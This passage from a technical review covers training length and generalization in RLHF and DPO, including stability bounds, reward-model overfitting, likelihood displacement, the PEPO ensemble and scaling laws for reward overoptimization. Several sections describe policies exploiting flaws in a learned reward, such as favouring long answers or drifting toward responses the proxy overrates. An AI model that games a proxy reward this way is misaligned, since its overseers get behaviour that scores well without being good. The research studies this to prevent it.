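The last term is the stability bound, halved by averaging, and the other terms bound how far training still is from the minimum. For a fixed learning rate, the total is smallest when $\alpha T = (D/L)\sqrt{n/2}$. With the numbers above, $T$ is 7,071 steps (0.7 epochs) if $D = 1$, and 3.5 epochs if $D = 5$. A model that starts closer to its target needs a shorter run, which agrees with Sun and Raskutti's analysis of pretrained transformers. But this calculation minimizes an upper bound, so a different length may minimize the actual loss.

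The advice changes if the learning rate can be tuned to the length of the run. The best bound is then

$$\frac{DL}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2 + \frac{n}{T}}$$

which keeps falling as $T$ grows. Each extra epoch comes with a lower learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates barely rises, from $0.58\,D\sqrt{n}/L$ for one epoch to $0.71\,D\sqrt{n}/L$ for an unlimited number. The paper's title is therefore good advice at a fixed learning rate, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer few large steps to many small ones.

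An explicit quadratic penalty on the weights can remove the dependence on length. It gives the loss a curvature of at least some $\gamma$ in every direction, so each step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most $1 - \alpha\gamma$. This shrinkage eventually offsets the separation caused by the altered example, and $\epsilon$ never exceeds $2L^2/(\gamma n)$, where $L$ now bounds the gradient of the penalized loss. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.02 for a run of any length, the same as for one epoch without a penalty.

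### What changes for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex. Where it curves downwards, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to $1 + \alpha_t M$. With $M = 1$ and a constant learning rate of 0.01, that factor compounds to about $10^{43}$ over 10,000 steps, so the argument gives no useful bound.

Hardt and colleagues got around this by using the fact that the runs are identical until they first draw the altered example. The chance that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. If the learning rate falls quickly enough, it is already small when the runs begin to diverge. The proof assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that its gradient is at most $L$ and its curvature at most $M$ in size, and that the learning rate never rises and stays below $c/t$. Then, for any $t_0$ up to $n$,

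$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2L^2}{M(n-1)}\left(\frac{T}{t_0}\right)^{Mc}$$

Choosing $t_0$ to make the total roughly as small as possible gives the final bound:

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{1 + 1/(Mc)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{Mc+1}}\;T^{\frac{Mc}{Mc+1}}$$

The table compares the three bounds for 10,000 examples with $L = 1$.

| Loss | Learning rate | Bound after 1 epoch | Bound after 3 epochs |
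|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Convex with a penalty, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Non-convex, $M = c = 1$ | $1/t$ | 0.028 | 0.049 |

The non-convex numbers are reassuring only because the learning rate falls to a ten-thousandth of its initial value by the end of the first epoch. Fine-tuning schedules keep the rate near its peak for much longer. Such a schedule can still satisfy the condition with a larger $c$, but as $Mc$ grows the bound approaches $T/n$, which reaches 1 after one epoch. That bound is uninformative, because two losses between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. If training goes through the whole dataset in order, the period in which the runs are identical ends within the first epoch, so it gives no protection in later epochs.

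Real networks are more stable than this proof guarantees. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on data that differed in one example, using three image datasets and a small language-modelling task. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth. This distance usually rose together with the gap between training and test error, and halving the learning rate roughly halved that gap. When the differing example came at the very start of training, the weights diverged faster, as the proof suggests.

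These experiments support the general pattern, but the networks started from random weights and the proofs cover only plain stochastic gradient descent. Hardt and colleagues left open whether momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the current one, preserves stability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) concludes that it does. Adam also rescales the step for each weight separately, and neither convexity nor a limit on the gradient controls that rescaling.

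### Why more steps can improve the bound in RLHF

A longer run is better in the analysis by Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They study a policy that trains on $n$ prompts to maximize reward minus a KL penalty. The reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response. The policies have the exponential form of this objective's exact solution, with adjustable weights $\theta$ in place of $\theta^*$. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy has weights $\theta^*$. The training algorithm uses the true reward, with no reward model in between, and the gradient of the objective is

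$$\nabla J_S(\theta) = V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^* - \theta)$$

Here $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance matrix of the features of the policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. Each prompt pulls the weights towards the same $\theta^*$, but only along directions in which the possible responses to that prompt differ.

Prompts can therefore leave some directions untrained. The paper's key assumption, feature coverage, is that the features of any response to any prompt lie almost entirely within the directions that the training prompts cover. The part outside those directions must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. This is weaker than requiring the prompts to cover every possible direction, but the assumption still fails if the training set largely misses some kind of request.

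Under these assumptions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, Li and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best policy as follows.

| Algorithm | Bound on the shortfall | Steps needed to halve the term in $T$ | Steps for that term to match $n^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on all prompts | $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$ | 16 times as many | $n^2$ |
| Stochastic gradient ascent | $T^{-1/8} + n^{-1/2}$ | 256 times as many | $n^4$ |

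The gap between training and expected performance has the same rates. With 10,000 prompts, the step counts in the last column are $10^8$ and $10^{16}$, so the bounds are far too loose to guide a real run. They are still interesting because they fall as $T$ grows, while those of Hardt and colleagues rise.

More training makes the algorithm more stable because changing a prompt does not change the target. The rewards contain no errors, so $\theta^*$ has a zero gradient on every set of prompts. More training brings the gradient closer to zero, and under feature coverage, any two policies with near-zero gradients perform almost equally well on new prompts. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, replacing a noisy example moves the minimum of the training loss, so two long runs settle in different places.

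The KL penalty keeps that target finite. Without it, the weights would grow without limit. The theorem also applies to the checkpoint with the smallest gradient over all training prompts, and a longer run can only add checkpoints to choose from. Developers often keep the last checkpoint instead, and Li and colleagues say that covering it would need stronger assumptions.

This argument does not account for reward error. In practice, training uses a reward model's estimate $\hat\theta$, so every prompt pulls the policy towards $\hat\theta$ instead of the true value. Suppose a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and A is truly better than B by 1 point of reward. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy chooses A 73% of the time. If the reward model swaps the two scores, training moves the policy towards choosing A only 27% of the time. Replacing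 one training prompt out of thousands would hardly change this result. The run is stable and its score on new prompts agrees with its training score, but the policy gets worse with every step.

Li and colleagues tested their rates in simulations with 24 and 32 feature dimensions, not on language models. They warn that developers who rely on the linear-reward assumption in safety-critical uses could underestimate alignment errors. They also note that a stable algorithm will pass on any social biases in its training data.

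*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) does include a learned reward. It assumes linear rewards and log-linear policies, and bounds the shortfall in true reward after training on $n$ preference pairs. In RLHF, the error from unfinished policy optimization shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The error from estimating the reward shrinks only with more data, roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ reward features. If no linear function matches the true reward, RLHF also has a constant error that neither more data nor more steps can remove. Adjusting $\beta$ can reduce the corresponding error in DPO.

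These bounds never rise with the number of training steps, but true quality can still fall during a run. They limit how bad a policy can be at a given training length without showing whether an earlier checkpoint was better. Deciding when to stop training on a misspecified reward therefore requires a different theorem.

### DPO after a limited number of steps

Many generalization results assume that training reaches a nearly optimal loss, which DPO runs rarely reach. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, instead followed the margin on each preference pair while the loss was still a sizeable fraction of its starting value. They did not use algorithmic stability, but they studied the same question of how well a model does on new examples after a given amount of training.

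In the case they could solve, only the model's output layer trains and each response is a single token. Write $g(x)$ for the model's fixed internal representation of prompt $x$, and $\mathbf{y}_w$ and $\mathbf{y}_l$ for vectors that mark the preferred and rejected tokens. The DPO margin $m_j$ on pair $j$ then changes at the rate

$$\tau\,\frac{dm_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\;\big[(\mathbf{y}_{w,j} - \mathbf{y}_{l,j})\cdot(\mathbf{y}_{w,i} - \mathbf{y}_{l,i})\big]\;\big[g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)\big]$$

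where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\tau$ is an inverse learning rate. Training on pair $i$ raises the margin on pair $j$ if the two share preferred or rejected tokens and their prompts have similar representations. The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the usual DPO gradient weight on pair $i$.

The theorem assumes that the data express $K$ values, such as risk aversion or open-mindedness. Each value has one cluster of prompts that agree with it and one of prompts that oppose it, with $Q$ examples in each. The directions for different values are at right angles. The conditions on the clusters' spread imply that a typical prompt lies at most about 0.07 from the centre of its cluster, while the two centres for a value are 2 apart, so new prompts are easy to classify.

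Each value supplies only $1/K$ of the data, and pairs about other values contribute little to its margins. The margins therefore grow at a rate proportional to $1/K$. At time

$$\tau_1 = \frac{K\tau\log 3}{5\beta^2}$$

every training margin lies between 0.027 and 1.10, with high probability. A new prompt from one of the same clusters has almost the same similarities to the training data, so its margin follows nearly the same path. The proportion of new pairs with a negative or zero margin is at most

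$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

For ten values, this bound is above 1 until each cluster has about 730 examples, then falls quickly. Im and Li say near-zero error requires more than 875 examples per cluster, or 17,500 in all. The examples needed per cluster grow only with the logarithm of $K$, but the training time $\tau_1$ grows in proportion to $K$. At a fixed learning rate, a dataset with twice as many values needs twice as many steps, but not more epochs, because the dataset is at least twice as large.

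A positive margin means that training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response, but the policy may still be more likely to give the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.027 improves the odds by a factor of 1.3, so the theorem guarantees that the policy favours the preferred response only if the reference policy favoured the rejected one by less than that. Im and Li also note that the policy cannot come to favour the preferred response by time $\tau_1$ if the reference policy favoured the rejected one by a factor of more than $3^{1/\beta}$, which is about 59,000 here. Longer training raises both thresholds.

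Experiments on real models support the prediction that diverse data slow learning. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements from 1 to 16 personas and asked whether each statement was something the model would say. The margins grew more slowly when the data contained more personas, whether Im and Li trained only the last layer or the whole network. Across three models, a linear fit between the number of personas and the test error explained 95% to 99% of the variation. The experiments don't test the specific sample sizes in the theorem.

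The theorem assumes equal clusters, so it also misses a risk of stopping early. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li showed that DPO learns a preference faster when the model's representations of its two sides are easier to tell apart. A model trained briefly can therefore learn some values well and others barely at all. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, they extended their finite-step analysis to mislabelled and uncertain preferences, where generalization gets worse as the noise rate rises.

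### Stable learning of a flawed reward

All these guarantees apply to new prompts or preference pairs from the same source as the training data. Li and colleagues also cover responses written by the trained policy, but only because the true reward scores them. If a learned reward model scored them instead, stability would show that the proxy reward carries over to new prompts, but it would guarantee nothing about the gold reward, so it can't rule out overoptimization.

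Uniform stability extends to unfamiliar prompts in a limited sense, because its definition takes the worst case over every possible test example. Two runs whose training data differ in one example must have similar losses even on a prompt unlike anything in the data, but both may behave badly on it. Inferring good performance from stability requires the new example to come from the training distribution, so these theorems do not cover alignment generalization or rule out emergent misalignment.

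A stable algorithm can also reliably learn a flaw in the preferences. Suppose raters tend to choose the longer of two responses, regardless of content. Replacing one pair out of 10,000 leaves that tendency in place, so a stable algorithm will learn it in almost every run. Held-out pairs labelled by the same raters will contain it too, so the model's preference for length will lower the held-out loss.

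## What happens when a model trains longer on a fixed set of preferences?

In experiments on fixed datasets, the point at which a model starts to get worse depends on the kind of training. Reward models usually peak within one or two epochs. Supervised models can keep improving for longer, even while their held-out loss rises. A DPO policy may start to get worse before the end of the first epoch. Stability bounds grow with the number of steps, but they don't show when a real model will reach this point.

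### Why reward models train for one epoch

The one-epoch custom goes back at least to InstructGPT, the OpenAI assistant introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each pair of responses in a ranking became one comparison. With nine responses, each one appears in eight comparisons. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because that pass included up to eight updates on the same response. Keeping all the comparisons for a prompt in one batch removed the overfitting and improved validation accuracy. An epoch count can therefore understate how often a model has trained on the same text.

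Later projects also stopped after one epoch. *HelpSteer3* (2025) did so when training a reward model on about 12,000 preference pairs, on the grounds that Bradley-Terry models overfit beyond that. It saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, and the one at step 80 of 94 had the lowest validation loss. The difference between that checkpoint and the next may be noise, but a second epoch would have helped little.

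Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, traced the overfitting to pairs of responses that the dataset compares too rarely. In their example there are three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that this single comparison favors the third response. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third response's learned reward rises above the first's, without limit. A policy that fully optimizes the learned reward always gives the third response, whose true reward is 0.

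The ranking is different after one gradient step. If all rewards start equal, the first step over the full dataset changes each response's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose the first response beats the second in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and loses to the third.

| Response | True reward | Wins minus losses | Rank after one step | Rank at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
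| First | 1 | +461 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | −462 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | +1 | 2 | 1 |

The wrong ranking also takes a long time to appear. With small gradient steps, once the model has learned the gap between the first two responses to within 5%, it takes about 80 times as much training in total before the third response overtakes the first. Stopping between those two points gives the right top choice. This is another case where the model learns one direction quickly and another slowly, with a mislabelled pair in the slow direction.

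Wins minus losses is a crude score, though. A response that wins 600 comparisons out of 1,000 scores 200, while one that wins 95 out of 100 scores only 90. A very short run therefore favours responses that appear often. Zhu and colleagues regard this as useful caution about responses with little evidence behind them, but they point out that a reward model's estimates after one step may be far from the true rewards.

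### Softening the labels

Their remedy changes the labels during training. Let $q$ be the label on a pair, starting at 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each epoch, the method mixes in the model's own prediction:

$$q \leftarrow (1-b)\,q + b\,\sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)$$

Here $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the current rewards of the two responses, and $b$ sets how fast the labels change. For a common comparison, the rewards settle near the right values before the labels have changed much. For a rare one, the label moves towards one half while the rewards are still almost equal, so training stops pushing them apart.

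In theory, the method still needs a stopping point. Zhu and colleagues' equations for it have only one finite equilibrium, where every label is one half and the model scores both responses equally, so an endless run would erase the preferences the model had learned. Their guarantee covers runs that are long enough for the rewards to settle but too short for the labels on common pairs to move far.

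The experiments used public data about helpful and harmless answers, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the ground-truth labels. Ordinary reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one to two epochs, but with softened labels the held-out loss kept falling. Softened labels also helped in reinforcement learning, where a small policy lost true reward after a few thousand steps against the ordinary reward model but kept gaining against the one trained on softened labels. The implementation also returned to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, so early stopping may account for part of the improvement.

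Extra epochs can also make no difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. To check whether these models needed more steps, they ran four epochs instead of one, but the gold score of the responses chosen with the reward model did not change. One epoch on four times as much data, which takes the same number of steps, did substantially better because the added data contained information that repeating a small dataset could not supply.

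This control used unusually clean labels because a larger reward model acted as the gold standard, and the response it scored higher always counted as the preferred one. Human labels are noisier. That difference may explain why training for four epochs did no harm here, while others have seen reward models deteriorate after one or two epochs.

### Supervised models and held-out loss

By contrast, InstructGPT's supervised model improved when trained past its lowest validation loss. OpenAI trained it on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs. Validation loss got worse after the first epoch, but further epochs raised both the reward model's scores and the human ratings, though the ratings did not necessarily keep rising through the sixteenth. OpenAI picked the final supervised model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

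A likely reason is that the loss depends on the probability of one person's exact wording. A model that becomes more confident in its own way of answering gives less probability to other good answers, which raises the loss. The people who rate its responses see only the text, not these probabilities. Similarly, the image classifier in the experiment by Soudry and colleagues made fewer mistakes even as its validation loss more than doubled.

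Newer experiments suggest that the best training length also depends on the examples. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained agents for four epochs, or 1,396 steps, on several versions of a dataset. On three versions, the held-out loss followed much the same path, with a minimum near step 600. One of these three agents then dropped from an average of 50.0% on four benchmarks to 45.1% by the end of training. The other two scored highest at the final step, so stopping at the loss minimum would have been the right choice only for the first.

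Held-out loss can also keep falling while the model gets worse. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two open-weight Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to Cantonese. Over three epochs of SFT, the validation loss of both models fell until the last step, but their average benchmark scores dropped by 20.5 and 12.5 points, respectively. A quarter of the 8B model's training examples had no reasoning trace, because the developers wanted it to also be able to answer directly. The model learned to skip its reasoning in 64.5% of responses. If the validation examples had the same mixture, this habit would have lowered the loss on them too.

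### After DPO has separated a pair

For one DPO pair with margin $m$, a gradient step moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term in the gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its weight, $\sigma(-m)$, falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.12 when the margin $m$ reaches 2, 0.01 at 4.6 and 0.00005 at 10.

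The training logs of CantoneseLLM v2 show how soon this can happen. After SFT, Cheng and colleagues trained the 8B model with DPO for one epoch of 724 steps, with 16 pairs per step. Accuracy here means the share of pairs with a positive margin.

| Step | Share of the epoch | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | Training accuracy reaches 1.000 |
| 100 | 14% | Validation accuracy is 98.5% |
| 724 | 100% | Validation accuracy is 99.2% |

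By about a fifth of the way through the run, the average implicit reward was roughly 95 for preferred responses and −76 for rejected ones. If these figures are log-ratios not yet multiplied by $\beta = 0.1$, the typical margin was about 17 and the gradient weight about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. If they already include $\beta$, the weight was even smaller. The logged gradient was zero at some steps, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of the run carried no information.

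The two responses in each of these pairs were usually easy to tell apart, because in 88% of the pairs only one response contained reasoning. Only 1.3% of the 30B model's pairs differed in that way. Its accuracy levelled off at 92.6%, and its gradients stayed about the same size throughout the epoch. How much of an epoch is useful therefore depends heavily on how similar the two responses in each pair are.

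DPO also had an unwanted side effect that did not show up in the accuracy or the gradients. Cheng and colleagues had selected pairs in which the preferred response gave the longer final answer. The instructions in their benchmark were to reply with a single letter, but the share of replies that did so fell from 70% after SFT to 10% after DPO. They evaluated only the finished models, so it is unclear whether the 8B model would have followed the instruction more often at step 100.

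A pair's probabilities still change when its gradient weight is small, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Updates on the hard pairs therefore also change the probabilities of the responses in the easy ones. Sasaki and Sato found that a tenth of the pairs supplied about half of the total gradient weight by the third epoch, so the hard pairs can have a large influence.

The optimizer may also offset the effect of fading gradients. As Gao and colleagues note, Adam is insensitive to the scale of the loss. If the gradients on all pairs shrink together, Adam soon compensates, and the weights keep moving at a similar speed. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size, has a similar effect. The 30B Cantonese model had gradients of about 50 and a limit of 1, so a gradient half as large would still have been clipped to 1.

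### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so both responses can become less likely while the loss falls. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Suppose the reference policy gives 40% of its probability to the preferred response, 40% to the rejected one and 20% to everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two trained policies below have the same loss.

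| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Trained, version 1 | 0.79 | 0.0079 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Trained, version 2 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.49 |

Both versions make the preferred response 100 times as likely as the rejected one. But in Version 2, the preferred response is a quarter as likely as it was before, and the model nearly always writes a response that no rater compared.

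Some decline is normal. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference policy has usually had SFT on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its own samples. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

which can never be positive. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, this average was −0.25 even though A had become more likely. Any change in the policy pulls this average down, including a good one.

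Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the decline in the likelihood of the preferred responses. The win rate first rose as this likelihood declined, then fell once the decline was large enough. A falling likelihood is therefore not by itself a reason to stop training, although a large fall may be.

When the responses in the preference pairs become less likely, other responses must become more likely, and the loss does not directly limit which ones. Rafailov and colleagues isolated this effect in a toy problem where a small network picks one of three actions at each point in a tree. The dataset held a single preference between two action sequences, and the network first had supervised training on the preferred one. DPO then moved substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset, while both sequences in the pair became less likely. Two related losses had the same effect.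 A language model can produce vastly more sequences, and a preference dataset covers almost none of them.

The decline is not inevitable. In the Cantonese runs, the preferred responses became much more likely, as their average reward of 95 shows. The 8B reference model usually skipped its reasoning, so these responses were unusual for it, and their probability started low and could rise.

For some tasks, a fall in the preferred response's probability may be a better warning sign than accuracy. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO settings, which varied in $\beta$, learning rate and number of steps, on a customer-service benchmark. An increase in the probability of correct responses over the reference model was a better guide to the best checkpoint than the margin or accuracy. One overfitted model scored only 0.01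 on banking tasks. This seems to conflict with the results on summaries, but the tasks differ. A model that becomes less likely to write one good summary of a Reddit post can still write another, while a booking system may accept only one correct command. Sixteen settings on one benchmark are too few to settle the question.

### How soon the win rate peaks

The experiments by Rafailov and colleagues remain the most detailed measurements of DPO within a single epoch. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of $\beta$ for each, and scored four intermediate checkpoints and the final one. They also compared DPO with two other losses on the same margin $m$, SLiC's $\max(0, 1-m)$ and IPO's $(m-1)^2$. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair apart. A negative number means the loss pulls the pair back together.

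| Loss | $m = 0$ | $m = 0.5$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| SLiC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | 2 | 1 | −2 | −8 |

With all three losses, the final win rate rose and then fell as a smaller $\beta$ let the policy move further from the reference. In most of the loosely constrained 6.9B runs, the win rate during training peaked about a quarter of the way through the epoch. The 1B model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO was the most robust of the three losses, with lower divergences at the same $\beta$ and little or no overoptimization in the 6.9B model.

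Unlimited margin growth does not fully explain the decline. DPO's margins can grow forever on separable data, but SLiC, which stops pushing a pair apart once its margin passes 1, performed much like DPO. IPO's advantage may come from pulling back the pairs that overshoot, though this comparison alone can't prove it.

With SLiC, as with DPO, accuracy on the preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. With IPO, there was a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and there was no relation among models of the same size.

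### The case against stopping very early

Even if loosely constrained runs peak after a quarter of an epoch, response length is one reason to be cautious about stopping sooner. Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to new prompts and measured how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward a linear fit on response length could explain. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the reference policy.

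They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or one that must stay close to its starting point, relies on the simplest feature that separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. A very short run also keeps the model close to its starting point, so its checkpoint may have learned little beyond a preference for long answers. The evidence for this is indirect, because the comparison varied the KL budget through $\beta$, and a strong penalty is different from a short run. But the idea fits the theory of early stopping, in which an early checkpoint reflects mostly what the model learns fastest.

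Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the training of the 2.8B model, but it still overoptimized, perhaps even more than the version trained without the penalty. At small divergences, it also had a lower win rate than that version. Length is therefore only one of the features that a policy can exploit.

### More recent models

The same rise and fall appears in newer models, but often much later. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* trained Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a 34-billion-parameter Yi model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses scored by GPT-4. Another language model then compared each checkpoint's answers to 805 prompts with those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

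That is several times as long as the quarter of an epoch in the summarization experiments. The two sets of runs differ in almost everything, including data, models and training method. The newer runs used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen, and a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1. A stopping point measured in epochs in one setting is therefore a poor guide to another.

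*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three epochs to be less ready to approve of whatever users had done. The approval rate kept falling with more epochs. The paper suggests overoptimization as a possible cause, because the real goal was to approve as often as a reasonable person would, and the training objective only approximated that. The result is only suggestive here, because each epoch repeated every stage of the method and the preference data may not have stayed fixed.

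### An ensemble instead of a stopping point

*Provably avoiding over-optimization* also proposes a method, PEPO, that aims to make longer training safe. PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one adapter on each, with a slightly modified DPO loss that demands smaller margins. To answer a prompt, it combines the resulting policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_L$ by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives a response. Leaving out a correction term for each policy, the rule is

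$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \propto \min_{\ell}\, \pi_\ell(y \mid x)$$

If three policies give a response probabilities of 0.6, 0.02 and 0.01, the combination uses the lowest, 0.01. This guards against the kind of accident that Zhu and colleagues described, because a single misleading comparison falls into only one part of the data and so doesn't train the other policies to favour the same bad response.

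The error bound for PEPO depends on how well the data cover the best policy, whereas the bound for DPO depends on the policy they cover worst. Suppose a prompt has three responses, which make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the data, and the first is the best. The coverage factor in PEPO's bound is then $1/0.5 = 2$. In DPO's bound it is $1/0.01 = 100$, the factor for a policy that always gives the rare response, because the data contain so little evidence that this response is bad. The proof covers only problems small enough to list every prompt and response, so it doesn't extend to language models.

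In the experiments, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, as long as the ensemble was large enough. Three policies were enough for Llama and two for the 7B models. Using more made the Zephyr and Mistral models worse, because each policy had less data to learn from. PEPO also beat two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization when each method was compared at its best epoch.

| Method | Llama win rate | Mistral win rate |
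|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χ²PO, which penalizes large departures from the reference more heavily | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with an added SFT loss | 69.7% | 72.4% |

The comparison by epoch somewhat favors PEPO because, at the same batch size, each of its three policies makes only a third as many updates per epoch as the DPO model. Some of PEPO's apparent resistance to long training may come from training less. All the runs also used a single random seed.

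Each extra epoch still moves the policies in PEPO's ensemble further apart, although PEPO filters out much of the damage when it generates a response. The exact version of PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it only if the others also assign it a high enough probability. As training continued, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, which means that the policies were diverging. Evaluating one model with this version took about 80 hours on a single GPU, compared with 1.25 hours on the same hardware for a faster approximation, which combines the policies one token at a time and produced most of the published results.

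## How does true quality change as a model is optimized against a learned reward?

True quality tends to rise and later fall as reinforcement learning continues, much as the win rate does in DPO. Gao and colleagues measured this curve in enough detail to fit equations to it, and one of them gives a formula for the best stopping point.

### A reward model in place of human raters

Tracking true quality through a whole run would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both that proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model, whose score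 is the gold reward.

They optimized the policy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the weights stay fixed, the policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in each update. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

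Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures the difference between the proxy and its labeller, but not the difference between what raters choose and what people want.

### Two scaling laws

The equations use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because the divergence grows with the square of a small change. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the divergence after training was 0.203 nats. If each probability had moved half as far, it would have been 0.047 nats, a little under a quarter as much. The square roots are 0.45 and 0.22, so $d$ roughly halves when the change halves, as a distance would. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the general argument and reports that the reward model's score rose in an approximately straight line against $d$.

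The gold reward bends away from such a line. With the starting policy at zero and the gold reward scaled to unit variance, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Here $\beta$ measures how quickly the gains erode as the policy moves away from its starting point, and is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$. Its formula can't hold very close to the start, where the slope is infinite.

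Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6 nats, and the law then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats. They did not test the reinforcement learning law this way, although fits to the early part of the reinforcement learning curves also extrapolated well.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike those in its training data. Larger proxies seem to have made fewer such errors, since $\beta$ fell smoothly with proxy size in the reinforcement learning fits while $\alpha$ hardly changed. Random error in the proxy would not explain the decline. Suppose the gold reward is Gaussian and the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If the two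 variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls.

### From divergence to training steps

Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of PPO steps. That makes $d$ roughly proportional to the step count, and the reinforcement learning law becomes a curve of true quality against training length. Its slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which is zero at

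$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and let $d$ grow by 0.02 per step. The peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} = 4.48$, near step 224.

| Steps | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1.3 | 1.07 | 60% |
| 112 | 5.0 | 1.52 | 85% |
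| 224 | 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 336 | 45 | 1.60 | 89% |
| 448 | 80 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 609 | 148 | 0.00 | 0% |

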